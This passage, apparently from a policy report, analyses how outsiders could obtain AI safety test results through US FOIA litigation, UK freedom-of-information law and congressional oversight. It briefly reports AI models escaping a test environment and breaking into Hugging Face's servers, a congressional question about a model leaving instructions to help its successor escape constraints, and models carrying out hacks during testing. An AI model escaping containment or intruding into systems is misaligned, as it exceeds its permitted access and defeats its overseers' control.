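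In a motion filed with the suit, Protect Democracy (2026) asked the court to make the agencies finish their searches by 15 September and release the records by 30 September, with a *Vaughn* index of anything they withheld. It chose the second date because Congress had set legal protections for companies that share cybersecurity information to expire that day, and an official had said that GOLD EAGLE depended on them. The group also argued that developers release new models every few weeks or months, so the government could apply the secret rules several times before an ordinary FOIA case ended.

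The complaint also cited an incident in July, when OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI and outside evaluators published detailed accounts within about six weeks. Protect Democracy argued that researchers trying to prevent a repeat could not tell whether the government tested for that kind of behaviour in its review.

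Protect Democracy's wider concern is favouritism. Its *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026) accused the administration of using regulation to set companies against one another and of retaliating against AI companies that restricted how others could use their technology. If the rules are secret, an excluded company cannot easily show that officials treated it differently from a rival.

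### 132 pages in September

OSTP, the agency that had asked for the request to be sent again, released the first records within two weeks of the lawsuit. The cognitive scientist and AI critic Marcus (2026) described the 132 pages in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*. Officials had redacted nearly everything of substance, but the pages did show that OSTP's director, Michael Kratsios, and the US chief technology officer, Ethan Klein, were involved in the discussions.

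On 15 September the two sides filed a joint status report in which Protect Democracy narrowed its request. It now wanted:

- the text of the framework;
- records given to AI companies that disclosed the terms for joining GOLD EAGLE;
- the documents identifying the framework's trusted partners;
- records identifying the legal authority for both programmes.

The original request covered any record identifying a company that officials had even considered for either programme, which could have meant searching months of emails. The new version gave up much of this and covered only a few specific documents, which made it harder for the agencies to blame delay on the size of the search.

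Protect Democracy also reached an agreement with the government in September, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. El-Mallawany had told Marcus that she expected to agree a production schedule soon. Such a schedule commits an agency to finish its review by a certain date, but the agency can still claim exemptions then.

### The refusal of 30 October

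ONCD wrote to Protect Democracy on 30 October on behalf of all four agencies. The AI news site Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) describes the letter and its accompanying index in detail. The agencies had found 30 records totalling 60 pages. They withheld every page and said they could not reasonably separate and release any part of the records.

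| Records | Pages | Date | FOIA exemptions claimed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The framework | 7 | 31 July 2026 | 1, 3 and 5 |
| A draft executive order on AI security | 7 | 24 May 2026 | 5 |
| 28 communications telling AI companies which trusted partners could have early access to a model | 46 | 25 June to 17 September 2026 | 1, 3 and 4 |

The index lists the framework as a Word document called "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models". The communications are emails, apart from one Commerce Department letter, and the earliest predates the framework by five weeks, so officials were deciding who could have early access before they had finished the rules for doing so. They were still sending approvals more than two weeks after Protect Democracy sued.

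The government cited the draft executive order as the document covering the legal basis for both the framework and GOLD EAGLE. The draft dates from nine days before Trump signed Executive Order 14409 and includes discussion between ONCD and the Office of Legal Counsel, the Justice Department office that gives the executive branch legal advice. If the searches were thorough, the four agencies have no later record that sets out the legal authority for either programme. The index also lists nothing described as terms for joining GOLD EAGLE. Companies may have joined without written terms, or the agencies may have failed to find them.

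Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on the exemptions by 6 November, and there appear to be no reports of one since. The lawsuit led to a search and an itemised refusal in under two months, but the text of the framework remains secret.

### An unclassified framework withheld as classified

In August the White House official had spoken of the framework as though it were unclassified. The government withheld it in October under Exemption 1, which covers classified information, and said that disclosure "reasonably could be expected to cause grave damage to national security".

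A few explanations could reconcile the two. The official may have been speaking loosely, since the remark was about unclassified "things" in general. An anonymous comment to a reporter is also weak evidence in court. Or officials may have classified the framework later, which US rules have long allowed even after someone has requested a document.

It is also possible that only part of the framework is classified. It might repeat the classified threshold at which a model becomes "covered", although the people briefed in August said it had no clear definition of a covered model. Protect Democracy says in its complaint that it is not asking for classified benchmarks or thresholds. If those were the only classified parts, ONCD could black them out and release the rest.

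How officials handled the document also makes the claim harder to accept. They showed the framework to employees of several private companies. Officials may share classified information only with people with a security clearance and a need to know it, and it is unclear whether everyone in the room had a clearance. The ban on photographs suggests officials wanted to prevent leaks, but they could have wanted that for an unclassified document too. The same doubt applies to the 28 communications, which the government sent to AI companies.

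The government still has a reasonable security argument for withholding some of this material. A hostile state could use a list of organisations with early access to a powerful hacking model to choose targets, and details of how the government stores unreleased models could help a thief. These are much stronger reasons to withhold names and security arrangements than to withhold the steps of the review or the way a developer requests one. The framework is short, so the judge could read all of it in private and decide whether the two kinds of material can be separated. But judges usually defer to the government on classification, so it could win on Exemption 1 despite this awkward history.

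### The other exemptions

Exemption 4, which covers confidential business information, is the government's best argument for withholding the names of the trusted partners. The government says it derived the names from confidential customer lists that companies submitted to ONCD for national security purposes. Companies commonly keep such lists private. Under the 737 MAX ruling, the exemption can apply even though officials wrote the emails. A judge who accepts this argument could still order the release of anything in the emails that would not identify a customer, such as general conditions on access.

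The claim under Exemption 3 is harder to assess. It relies on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which protects information that companies share with the government about cyber threats and defences. A customer list does not obviously qualify. The framework is even less likely to, because the government wrote it to tell companies how the review works. The government would have to show that particular passages came from protected submissions.

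The letter cites the Exemption 5 privileges for presidential communications, internal deliberation and legal advice. Officials wrote the draft executive order before the president decided, and it includes a discussion with government lawyers. All three privileges could plausibly protect it, so Protect Democracy will probably not get it.

The White House called the framework complete on 3 August, and officials then presented it to outsiders as the process that developers would follow. Drafts and internal comments might still count as deliberation, but the finished rules seem unlikely to. Presidential communications privilege may be the stronger claim, since the framework resulted from a presidential order and White House offices helped to write it. But that privilege is meant to protect candid advice to the president, and this document was written for companies to use.

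Protect Democracy has a good case for obtaining at least part of the framework, but a poor one for the partners' names and the draft order. If it wins only in part, the public might learn how a review works but not who benefits from it or why the government thinks it is legal.

### What the suit leaves out

Protect Democracy asked for information about rules, participants and legal authority, so even a complete win in the lawsuit would not release any test scores. The request does not cover any of the five parts of the sample report.

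The group also did not sue NIST, which holds the US institute's records. BIS is part of the same department but has its own files. The request asked each agency to forward it if another agency held the records, but forwarding only helps with records the request describes. El-Mallawany's declaration describes the institute as the office that reportedly carries out the government's pre-release evaluations. It also cites an August essay by Jake Taylor, whom it describes as the institute's founding director, arguing for public, standardised testing tools. Taylor thought trusted and independent standards mattered more than any risk from disclosure.

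The framework could still help someone who later asks NIST for findings, because its confidentiality terms would be evidence under Exemption 4. A promise to developers that officials will keep test results private would make it easier for NIST to withhold scores from reviews under those terms, while a term letting the government publish its own conclusions would strengthen the requester's case. The requester would still need the relevant testing agreement, because it might contain different promises.

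The refusal to release the framework is a poor guide to whether NIST could keep its testing agreements secret. In a FOIA lawsuit over the agreements, NIST would have trouble arguing that a signed agreement with a company is an internal deliberation. It would probably rely mainly on Exemption 4, perhaps with Exemption 1 for terms about classified testing. NIST refused to share the OpenAI and Anthropic agreements with a reporter in 2024, but that was not a decision under FOIA.

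The lawsuit is a better guide to what could happen to the evaluation reports. ONCD claimed Exemption 1 for a document that a White House official had apparently treated as unclassified, and NIST could do the same with a report on a model's hacking or weapons abilities. Someone requesting such a report should also ask for any record showing who classified it, when and on what grounds, because if officials classified it only after the request arrived, the requester would have a reason to ask the judge to look more closely.

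## Requesting test findings under UK freedom of information law

An outsider can also get a binding disclosure order in the UK, for less than it costs to sue an American agency. The UK exemption for information given in confidence probably does not cover the institute's own scores. Officials could still withhold them under other exemptions, most of which require them to weigh the public interest. A cabinet minister can overrule some disclosure orders.

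### The institute's new department

The *Freedom of Information Act 2000* (2000) applies to every government department. The UK institute has no separate legal existence, so the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) has to handle requests for the institute's records as it would for any other team's. A 2025 contract notice on Find a Tender, the government's procurement website, called the institute "a directorate within" DSIT.

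The Prime Minister broke up DSIT in July 2026. According to the government's *Machinery of Government changes*, AISI was to move to the Cabinet Office, the department that supports the Prime Minister. Its *AI Security Institute* page now confirms the move, so information requests should go to the Cabinet Office.

The reorganisation could delay responses to requests. ICO's *Department for Business and Trade* (2026) is an enforcement notice about requests disrupted by an earlier reorganisation. The Information Commissioner, who enforces the act, issued it in April 2026, more than three years after that reorganisation.

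### From the request to the ministerial veto

A requester must write to the department, which can be by email, and give their name, an address for replies and a description of the information. Officials must answer within 20 working days. They can take longer to weigh the public interest, but within the 20 days they must name the exemption and estimate when they will decide. In ICO's *Department for Science, Innovation and Technology* (2026), the Commissioner found that DSIT had missed the deadline and gave it 30 days to reply.

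A central government department can refuse a request that would cost more than £600 to answer, or 24 hours of work at the official rate of £25 an hour. Time spent finding and extracting the information counts towards the limit, but time spent deciding which parts are exempt does not. The ICO describes a 2020 case in which a tribunal counted the time staff would need to design a computer search, set it up and check the results, but not the time the computer took to run it. Officials may also add together the costs of requests from people who seem to be working together.

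The limit makes it risky to ask for everything about a model. DSIT used it to refuse a request for the ChatGPT history of Peter Kyle, then its secretary of state, because his personal and official prompts were mixed. Asking only for the scores would be safer, as with a request to NIST. The department must give reasonable help to someone whose request is too broad. A requester can also ask for a summary, which officials must provide if reasonably practicable.

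Someone whose request is refused first asks the department for an internal review, and can then complain to the Commissioner free of charge. The Commissioner can demand to see the withheld material, which the requester cannot do, and can order the department to release it. Either side can appeal to the First-tier Tribunal, which can reconsider the facts, and from there to the Upper Tribunal on points of law.

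This can still take months. One requester asked DSIT for an internal review on 3 February 2025 and got the Commissioner's decision on 11 November.

The government can also veto an order against a department, a power American agencies lack. Under section 53, a cabinet minister or the Attorney General can cancel the order by certifying, on reasonable grounds, that the department did not break the law. The certificate must go before Parliament. Ministers have rarely used this veto, and in 2015 the Supreme Court struck down its use to block the release of letters that the then Prince Charles had sent to ministers. The Court held that the Attorney General could not overrule a tribunal that had heard the evidence in full merely because he disagreed with it.

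A minister can use the veto only when the Commissioner accepts that an exemption covers a test result but orders its release in the public interest. The minister cannot veto a decision that no exemption covers the result.

### The main exemptions

Some exemptions are absolute, which means officials can withhold the information without weighing the public interest. Under the others, they can withhold it only if the public interest in withholding it outweighs the public interest in disclosure, so they must release it if the two are equal.

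| Section | What officials can withhold | Public-interest test? |
|---|---|---|
| 23 | Information from or about MI5, MI6, GCHQ and other listed security bodies | No |
| 24 | Other information, if withholding it is needed to safeguard national security | Yes |
| 27 | Information that would harm relations with another country, or that its government supplied in confidence | Yes |
| 35 | Information about the making of government policy | Yes |
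| 36 | Information that a minister reasonably believes would inhibit frank advice or otherwise harm the conduct of public affairs | Yes |
| 41 | Information that someone outside the department gave in confidence | No, but the law of confidence has its own public-interest defence |
| 43 | Trade secrets and information that would harm someone's commercial interests | Yes |
| 44 | Information that another law forbids officials to release | No |

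Officials often cite several exemptions and need only one to succeed. In *Cabinet Office (Central Government) IC-48449* (2021), a case about the investigation of a leak concerning the Chinese company Huawei, the Cabinet Office cited four. The Commissioner accepted one, under section 31, which protects law enforcement and official investigations, and this was enough to justify withholding the information.

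Sections 35 and 44 are the least likely to protect a test report. Section 35 covers policy-making, and a routine measurement of a model is not policy-making, though its score may influence policy. Section 44 applies when a law forbids disclosure, and the institute has no statute of its own that could contain such a ban. The Information Commissioner is covered by one, and the Commissioner's office used section 44 to withhold a confidential annex to one of its own decisions, according to a First-tier Tribunal ruling. A future statute for the institute could create a similar ban.

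### Did the institute obtain the scores from anyone?

Section 41 exempts information if the department obtained it from "any other person" and releasing it would be a breach of confidence for which someone could successfully sue. The first condition raises almost the same question as the American exemption for business information.

In *How do you apply section 41?*, the regulator, the ICO, tells officials that the section does not usually cover information they produced themselves. In its example, the culture department had sent the charity Stonewall information about itself for a ranking of employers. The department had obtained the rating that Stonewall sent back, but not the information it had written itself. The institute is in Stonewall's position when it gives Example-1 a score of 31 out of 50, because the institute produces the score and the company obtains it.

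The Commissioner took a similar view of an NHS England report on patients who had missed follow-up care. NHS England had obtained the data in the report from other NHS bodies, but section 41 did not cover the conclusions because NHS England had written them itself.

The most useful binding decision is the Upper Tribunal's *Information Commissioner v Driver and Thanet District Council* (2020). The council had banned live animal exports from Ramsgate after more than 40 sheep died, and later paid compensation because the ban was unlawful. It released the amounts but not the names of five exporters. The judge ruled that the council had obtained the names from the exporters, even though those names appeared in settlement agreements that both sides had written. He relied on an earlier case about companies seeking licences to sell controlled goods to Iran, in which the courts had asked where the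 information came from and ignored how officials had recorded it.

Under this reasoning, the company's own technical details stay confidential even if the institute copies them into a report. The reasoning gives weaker support for withholding the scores because, unlike the name of a company applying for a licence, a score doesn't exist until the institute chooses the tasks and runs the test.

The company's best reply also comes from the guidance, which treats a hospital's x-ray of a patient and a doctor's notes on a patient's symptoms as records of information that the patient provided. The company could argue that the institute, like the hospital, used its own staff and equipment to examine something private that an outsider had brought in.

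The x-ray example is more awkward for requesters than the American hearing-aid case, but it probably does not cover test scores. The guidance does not bind tribunals, and medical records have special protection because they are about someone's body. When a report combines the department's own work with information it received in confidence, the test in the guidance is whether disclosing the work would reveal that information. A score does not reveal how Company A built its filter. As in the US, the company would have a stronger argument about a version it never released.

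Even if a tribunal accepted the x-ray argument, the department would still have to show that the score was not already public, that it had a duty to keep the score confidential and that releasing it would harm the company. In a case about the condition of university buildings, a tribunal said that a breach-of-confidence claim had to be more likely than not to succeed, rather than just arguable.

The company would also lose if disclosure was justified in the public interest. The Court of Appeal refused to block a consultant's report that criticised the value for money of a plan to upgrade the London Underground, even though it drew on confidential bids. In an example from the guidance, a police force praises a new breathalyser while confidential documents cast doubt on its accuracy. Releasing the documents might be justified to correct the record. If Company A had advertised Example-1's refusals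 as reliable in long conversations, a requester could make the same argument for releasing the institute's contrary finding. But the First-tier Tribunal has explained that the weighing starts from a presumption that confidences should be kept.

Officials cannot bring their own work under section 41 just by promising the company secrecy. A clause in the testing agreement might create a duty of confidence, but officials would still have produced the score themselves. The position is less clear for tests run by outside contractors. The 2025 notice offered £5 million for outside support with research and evaluations. If a contractor ran the test, the department could say that it obtained the score from the contractor, but a requester would answer that the contractor was acting on the institute's behalf.

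The testing agreements themselves are mostly outside section 41, because tribunals treat contract terms as agreed between the parties rather than obtained by one from the other. The Department of Health lost this argument even though it said its contractor had supplied almost all the wording. Derry City Council also lost it, over a fax of proposed terms that the airline Ryanair had marked "private and confidential". Technical descriptions in a schedule can still fall under section 41, so Company A could protect a description of its filter but probably not the clause on who may publish the results.

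The institute's change of department should make little difference. The ICO's *What if you are a government department?* explains that one department cannot use section 41 to withhold information that another department supplied, unless it originally came from an outsider. Company A's details therefore stay protected in the Cabinet Office, but section 41 would not protect results from Home Office scientists.

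### Commercial harm and national security

Sections 24 and 43 can cover much of what section 41 leaves out, because neither depends on where the information came from.

Under section 43, officials can withhold a score if releasing it would, or would be likely to, harm Company A's commercial interests. The First-tier Tribunal requires harm that is "real, actual, or of substance". The exemption is in one way wider than the American one, because the commercial consequences of release can be enough to justify withholding the score. Company A could plausibly argue that releasing a poor score would send customers to a rival.

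A requester can answer a claim of commercial harm with the public-interest test. An accurate result may cost a company sales because it tells customers something they need to know. The government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet* describes the institute's work as giving the public "visible proof" of the UK's commitment to responsible AI. The institute has also published unflattering results for named OpenAI and Anthropic models, so officials would have to explain why a similar result for another company would do more damage.

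The closest decision about a technology company is ICO's *Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT)* (2025), which concerned ministers' meetings with Amazon about an £8 billion investment. DSIT released some information and withheld the rest under sections 36 and 43, and the Commissioner agreed. But investment talks are very different from a safety test. A company can reasonably expect some privacy while it negotiates, but the main purpose of a test is to find out something that matters to other people.

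Commercial sensitivity also fades. In 2025 an official *Advice letter* about a new job for Michelle Donelan, a former head of DSIT, said that most of the information she had seen in office had "moved on", including the technology behind frontier models. She had been out of office for just over nine months. A requester could argue the same about a model that its developer has since replaced.

Section 24 is a greater obstacle for results on hacking and weapons. In the same factsheet, the government says the institute looks for security risks and weaknesses in safeguards. If an attacker could use a result, the public interest in releasing it would have to be very strong.

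Much can depend on which exemption officials choose, as two decisions about another DSIT team show. In 2023 DSIT relied on section 36 to withhold information about its Counter Disinformation Unit. In ICO's *Department for Science, Innovation & Technology* (2023), the Commissioner accepted that the exemption applied but ordered disclosure in the public interest. The government later renamed the unit the National Security Online Information Team. When someone asked about its work around the 2024 election, DSIT relied on section 24, and in ICO's *Department for Science, Innovation and Technology* (2025) the Commissioner upheld the refusal. The requests were for different information, so the choice of exemption may not fully explain the different outcomes.

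The second complaint did get the requester one more figure. According to the ICO, DSIT had given a total of 180 referrals for 2024 but refused to give the figure for June. It released that figure during the Commissioner's investigation. A complaint can make officials reconsider a weak claim even if they win on everything else.

Section 23 exempts information that relates to a security body, so it could matter whenever the institute works with GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency, which includes the National Cyber Security Centre. A joint report with GCHQ would be hard to obtain. Because the exemption is absolute, the public value of a finding would not count in favour of releasing it. A score that the institute produced alone should be outside the exemption.

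A requester may never learn which of the two security exemptions applies. In ICO's *Cabinet Office* (2025), the Commissioner let the Cabinet Office say that files were exempt under section 23 or section 24 without saying which. Departments do this to avoid revealing whether a security body was involved. The Cabinet Office had also answered that request late.

### Officials' other arguments

Developers give the institute access voluntarily, so the Cabinet Office could argue under section 36 that disclosure would lead them to stop. In September 2026 ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* reported that Anthropic had left the institute out of its pre-release testing for the first time. This shows that a company can withhold a model, but it is not evidence that one would do so because of a freedom-of-information release. The argument is also weaker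 for findings similar to those the institute already publishes.

Officials could use section 27 to withhold findings from joint work. AISI has an agreement with the US institute to test models together and share research, and it also has arrangements with Australia and Germany. If American scientists supplied a result in confidence, the Cabinet Office would have a good reason to withhold it. It could also argue that publishing findings on American models would annoy the US administration, which has stopped its own institute from doing so. But AISI reported on GPT-6 Astra in September, three months after the American halt, which makes that harm harder to prove.

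The act also has two exemptions based on plans to publish. Section 22 covers information that officials already intended to publish when the request arrived, if it is reasonable to make the requester wait. Section 22A covers results from a continuing research programme that will lead to a published report, if early release would harm the programme or the public body. That report does not have to include the requested results, so the institute could use plans for a general paper to delay releasing one model's scores. Both exemptions are subject to a public-interest test.

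A vague plan to publish may not justify withholding information under section 22. The Department for Work and Pensions withheld information about its AI tools because it intended to put that information on a public register. In ICO's *Department for Work and Pensions (DWP)* (2025), the Commissioner ruled that section 22 did not apply. If the institute refuses a request because it plans to publish, the requester should ask when officials decided to publish and what they had decided to include.

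Officials can sometimes refuse to say whether they hold the information. The tax authority, HMRC, did this when Thomas Elsbury asked about its use of generative AI. The Information Commissioner upheld the refusal, but the First-tier Tribunal overturned it. According to SCL's *First Tier Tribunal considers FOI request regarding use of generative AI tools*, the tribunal found that the need for accountability outweighed the speculative harm HMRC had described. Its decision in *Thomas Elsbury v The Information Commissioner* (2025) gave HMRC 35 working days to say whether it held the information and, if so, either release it or claim an exemption.

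The same could happen with a request about a particular model. In January 2026 an MP asked whether the institute had received early access to the latest models from OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta. Narayan replied that the government does not give "a running commentary on models being tested", citing commercial and security sensitivities. A requester can reduce this risk by asking about a model that the institute is publicly known to have tested.

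### Requests about the institute so far

The Commissioner does not appear to have ruled on the institute's test results or testing agreements. The requests about the institute that DSIT answered were on easier subjects.

On 20 September 2024 someone asked about an invitation-only conference that the institute was organising in San Francisco. In its *Response* (2024), sent within a week, DSIT explained whom it had aimed to invite and how it would handle travel costs, but withheld individual names as personal data. The requester complained that this did not give the selection criteria for everyone. DSIT disclosed more in October in its *Response* (2024) on participation in the conference.

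Another requester asked for details of the financial interests of Matt Clifford, an adviser with a role at the institute. DSIT said in its *Response* (2024) that it was publishing Clifford's declaration that day, and technically refused the request because the document was now available elsewhere. It also released his appointment papers, with personal details such as the value of his shareholdings removed.

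Eight days later DSIT published *Ian Hogarth's declared outside interests* (2024). Hogarth chaired the institute. In 2023 DSIT had told a House of Lords committee that its statement on managing his conflicts of interest was too commercially sensitive to publish. DSIT became more open about the same concern, though it did not exactly reverse its position, because the declaration is a different document.

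A request can also get a useful answer without producing a document. The consultancy Valliance asked what had come of the government's memorandum of understanding with OpenAI. DSIT replied that it had "not undertaken any trials" under the memorandum, according to UKTN's *No OpenAI trials have taken place since signing of UK MoU* (2026). The request concerned the use of OpenAI's technology rather than tests of its safety.

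These cases show that officials will answer narrow questions about people, events and agreements. They provide little evidence of how officials would handle requests for test scores, which a company would be more likely to oppose. Officials do not have to consult the company before releasing information, though the ICO's *What else do you need to consider?* recommends doing so for anything supplied in confidence.

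A good first request would ask for the institute's scores on one released Google DeepMind model and offer to exclude anything the company supplied. The institute has tested DeepMind's models but apparently not published results that name them. To refuse the request, the Cabinet Office would have to justify withholding the institute's own work.

### What a request for the sample report would produce

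The table assumes that the request reaches the Cabinet Office after Example-1 has gone on sale and that no security body helped with the testing.

| Part of the report | Main UK exemptions | Likely UK result | Likely US result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Model name and dates | 41 and 43, both weak after the model's release | Release | Release |
| 2. Test methods | 24 for the chemistry tests; 22A or 36 for tasks still in use | Release of a general description | Release of most of it |
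| 3. Scores | 43; 24 if they show a dangerous ability; 41 is doubtful | Release more likely than not, perhaps after a complaint | Release, perhaps only after a lawsuit |
| 4. Safeguard weakness | 24 and 43 | Withheld while attackers could use it, then uncertain | Uncertain |
| 5. Developer's details and comments | 41 and 43 | Withheld, unless there is a strong public-interest defence | Withheld |

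Test methods are easier to keep secret in the UK than in the US. The risk that developers will train models to pass a published test is unlikely to justify secrecy in the US, but a British minister could cite it under section 36. The institute could also argue under section 22A that early release would harm its research. Both arguments are weak for a test that the institute has retired.

The scores could be released or withheld in either country, but the decision would depend on different questions. An American judge would mainly ask whether the scores reveal something that belongs to Company A. The Commissioner would probably accept that the scores are the institute's own work and then ask how much harm their release would do. The UK also has no obvious counterpart to the American law that might let NIST protect joint research results for five years.

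The requester's chances of getting the finding about the safeguard weakness depend on whether the company has fixed it. Until it is fixed, officials can say that even a general description would tell attackers where to look. After that, the main reason for withholding the finding is to spare the company embarrassment, which is much harder to defend as in the public interest.

Part 5 is the only part that section 41 clearly covers. A British requester has a slightly better chance of getting it than an American one, because the law of confidence has a public-interest defence, which the American exemption for business information lacks. The defence might justify releasing a comment in which Company A admitted misleading customers, but probably not the details of how its filter works.

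## What Congress can obtain and make public

A congressional committee can demand even the parts of a test report that a FOIA requester would almost certainly not get, such as the developer's technical details. FOIA is "not authority to withhold information from Congress" (5 U.S.C. § 552(d)). A committee can also publish what it obtains, but no law requires it to.

Most of the members of Congress who have asked about the US institute have been in the minority, so the Commerce Department could ignore them. But Democrats won both houses in November 2026 and will hold subpoena power from 3 January 2027 (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026, *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda*).

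### What officials can still refuse

The Justice Department reads section 552(d) as covering each house, its committees and the chairs who act for them. It treats a request from any other member like a request from the public, subject to all the exemptions. The D.C. Circuit took a broader view in *Murphy v. Department of the Army* (1979). The court also held that an agency can show a document to a member of Congress and still withhold it from the public. NIST could therefore give a committee its report on Example-1 and refuse a journalist's request for it.

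Business secrecy is a weak reason for refusing a committee's request for information. In 1978 the same court let the Federal Trade Commission give oil companies' trade secrets to Congress over the companies' objections. The court said judges should presume that committees will handle such material responsibly.

Officials' main remaining ground for withholding records is executive privilege, the president's claim to keep some advice and deliberations confidential. Emails in which White House officials discussed stopping the institute's reports are the kind of record it is meant to protect. The claim is much weaker for test scores because, as under Exemption 5, they are facts and not advice. A committee is therefore more likely to obtain the institute's findings than the reasons they are secret.

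| Tool | Who can use it | What the executive can refuse | Likely time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letter | Any member | Everything | No deadline that binds |
| Hearing | The chair; in the House, the minority can call witnesses for one day | Attendance and answers, unless there is a subpoena | Weeks |
| Committee request | The chair | Everything, at the risk of a subpoena | Weeks or months of bargaining |
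| Funding condition | Both houses, with the president's signature or a two-thirds vote | Little, if the condition is in the act itself | Up to a year |
| Audit | Committee leaders for the Government Accountability Office; anyone can suggest one to an inspector general | Some intelligence and deliberative records | Often a year or more |
| Subpoena | Most House chairs alone; most Senate chairs with the minority's agreement or a vote | Records over which the president claims privilege | Months by agreement, years in court |

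### The letters since June

One of the first letters came in June from Senator Budd, a Republican who wanted the institute to keep publishing. On 3 August, five Democratic senators wrote to six officials, including the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick. Their letter, cited here as Senator Schiff's office's *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026), contains nine questions about how the administration decides to restrict a model, its legal authority for doing so, and the institute's role. The senators wanted an unclassified answer within 30 days, with a classified annex if necessary.

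The senators also described the secret concern behind the Commerce Department's June restrictions on Anthropic's models. Officials had since called it a narrow "jailbreak" finding, meaning a way round a model's safeguards. The senators did not ask for a copy of the finding in any of their nine questions.

Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House select committee on China, asked more directly about the halt in a letter to Lutnick on 13 August. Khanna (2026) requested the justification for blocking the institute's reports and for removing documentation about its testing agreements, with a deadline of 1 September. Most of the letter was about Chinese models. He cited reports that the institute's latest assessments of them no longer covered propaganda and censorship, although the administration had told the institute in its AI Action Plan to publish such evaluations "as appropriate".

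Reports on American models did not resume, whatever Lutnick told Khanna. The review framework was still secret when the senators' deadline passed. Gold (2026) reported in *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework* that two more Democratic senators asked in October about the industry's influence on the framework.

The Commerce Department's treatment of Zoe Lofgren shows how little a letter from the minority can achieve. She is the senior minority member of the House Science Committee, which oversees NIST. On 16 October she wrote that the department had not produced a single document or formally replied to any of her oversight requests in nearly two years. House Science Committee Democrats' *Lofgren Requests Answers to Outstanding Oversight Requests* (2026) gives her new deadline as 6 November, three days after the election. Her complaint was about her requests in general, so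 it is not evidence of a special policy on AI testing.

House Democrats also sent the developer OpenAI 23 questions in August, including whether a model had left instructions to help its successor escape its constraints. But according to Stanciuc's *Congress sends OpenAI 23 questions and a 24 August deadline* (2026), only the Republican Speaker, Mike Johnson, could make AI executives testify under oath.

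### The seven-member statute

A 1928 law, now section 2954 of title 5, lets minority members request information from an agency without the chair's agreement. If seven members of the House oversight committee ask for information within the committee's remit, the agency "shall" supply it. Five members of the Senate's Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee have the same right. The law does not extend this right to members of the Science Committee, so Lofgren would have needed colleagues on the oversight committee to make the request.

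The statute imposes a duty on the agency, but it is unclear whether a court would enforce that duty. In 2017 House Democrats used the statute to ask for records on the government building Donald Trump had leased for a hotel. The agency refused, and in 2020 the D.C. Circuit ruled that the members could sue. The Supreme Court agreed to hear the case in 2023, but the members dropped it and the Court vacated the ruling. After six years, no court had decided whether the members were entitled to the records.

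From January, Republicans rather than Democrats will need this statute. A group who share Budd's view could use it to ask for test results, and the Democratic chair might well support the request.

### Hearings and funding

At a hearing, a committee can obtain a finding and make it public at the same time. If a member asks NIST's director how many of the 50 tasks Example-1 solved and the director answers, the number is on the public record. The director could instead decline, or offer to answer in a closed session.

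A House Science subcommittee discussed the institute on 14 January 2026, five months before the halt, at a hearing called "Assessing America's AI Action Plan". The subcommittee's chair, the Republican Jay Obernolte, wanted to put the institute into law so that each administration would not "spin up a brand-new agency". MeriTalk reported that the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, agreed but said the institute should concentrate on standards. Obernolte considered its evaluations of models essential for regulators. By the time publication became the main issue, the committee had moved on to his bill. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported that the committee approved the bill on 25 June.

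More recent debate has been about the developers. *House Dems foreshadow an aggressive tone on AI, regulation* (Johnson, 2026) reports that House Democrats signalled in early December that they would investigate AI companies after models carried out hacks during testing. Republicans complained that the government was not enforcing existing laws. Such an investigation could well involve the institute, since a committee might ask what government testers had told a company to find out whether the company understood the danger.

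Congress also sets the institute's budget. Obernolte has said the institute probably needs close to $100 million a year, according to FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, about ten times its present budget. Congress could attach a condition to that money, such as withholding part of an office's budget until the institute has sent the committees every completed evaluation. Such a condition binds officials if it is in the text of the spending act. Instructions in the committee report published with the act are not law, but agencies usually follow them because the same committee writes next year's budget.

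Withholding money from the institute would be a mistake, because it did not order the halt and a smaller budget would mostly mean less testing. The condition would have more effect if it applied to the Commerce Secretary's office or the Office of the National Cyber Director, whose head was reportedly involved in the instruction.

The president could veto the act. Democrats won at least 258 House seats, according to PBS News' *Democrats clinch a historic House majority of at least 258 seats* (2026), which leaves them up to 32 short of the two-thirds needed to override a veto if every member votes. But a president who vetoes a spending act over one clause risks shutting down part of the government. The first budget that the new Congress will handle from the start is for the year beginning in October 2027. Congress would have to renew the condition every year.

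### Auditors

The Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits federal agencies for Congress. Its practice is to give requests from committees' ranking members the same priority as requests from chairs, so Lofgren did not need a majority to ask for an audit.

An agency that refuses GAO's formal demand for records has 20 days to explain why. GAO can then report the refusal to Congress and the president, and sue after another 20 days. The president or the White House budget director can block the lawsuit by certifying that the records are deliberative and that disclosure would substantially impair the government's work. GAO has rarely sued. In 2002 a judge dismissed its suit for records of Vice President Dick Cheney's energy task force, and GAO did not appeal. Congress strengthened GAO's right to sue in 2017.

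GAO must keep an agency's records as confidential as the agency itself must, so it would be unlikely to print Company A's technical details and would probably describe the institute's scores only in general terms. It could still publish a list of the evaluations the institute has finished, with the date and status of each. A FOIA requester could then use the list to ask for particular reports.

The Commerce Department's inspector general, its internal watchdog, has a legal right to the department's records and decides what to investigate. Lofgren asked the inspector general on 2 December to investigate conflicts of interest involving the chipmaker Nvidia, according to House Science Committee Democrats' *Ranking Member Lofgren Urges Commerce IG to Investigate Trump Administration Conflicts* (2026). She or anyone else could send a similar request about the institute's unpublished reports. The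 inspector general could see the reports and any instruction that reached NIST, but has no authority over the White House officials who reportedly gave it. The president can also dismiss inspectors general, and Trump removed more than a dozen in January 2025.

### Subpoenas after the change of control

A subpoena is a legal order to produce records or testify. Most House chairs can issue one alone. Most Senate chairs need the ranking member's agreement or a committee vote, according to Jenner & Block's *Democrats Flip the Senate*. The Senate Commerce Committee, which also oversees NIST, has this rule. Its Democrats could win a vote without Republican help, so the rule would do more to delay a subpoena to the administration than to prevent it. The chair of the Senate's homeland security committee can act alone after notifying the ranking member. Committees can change these rules in January.

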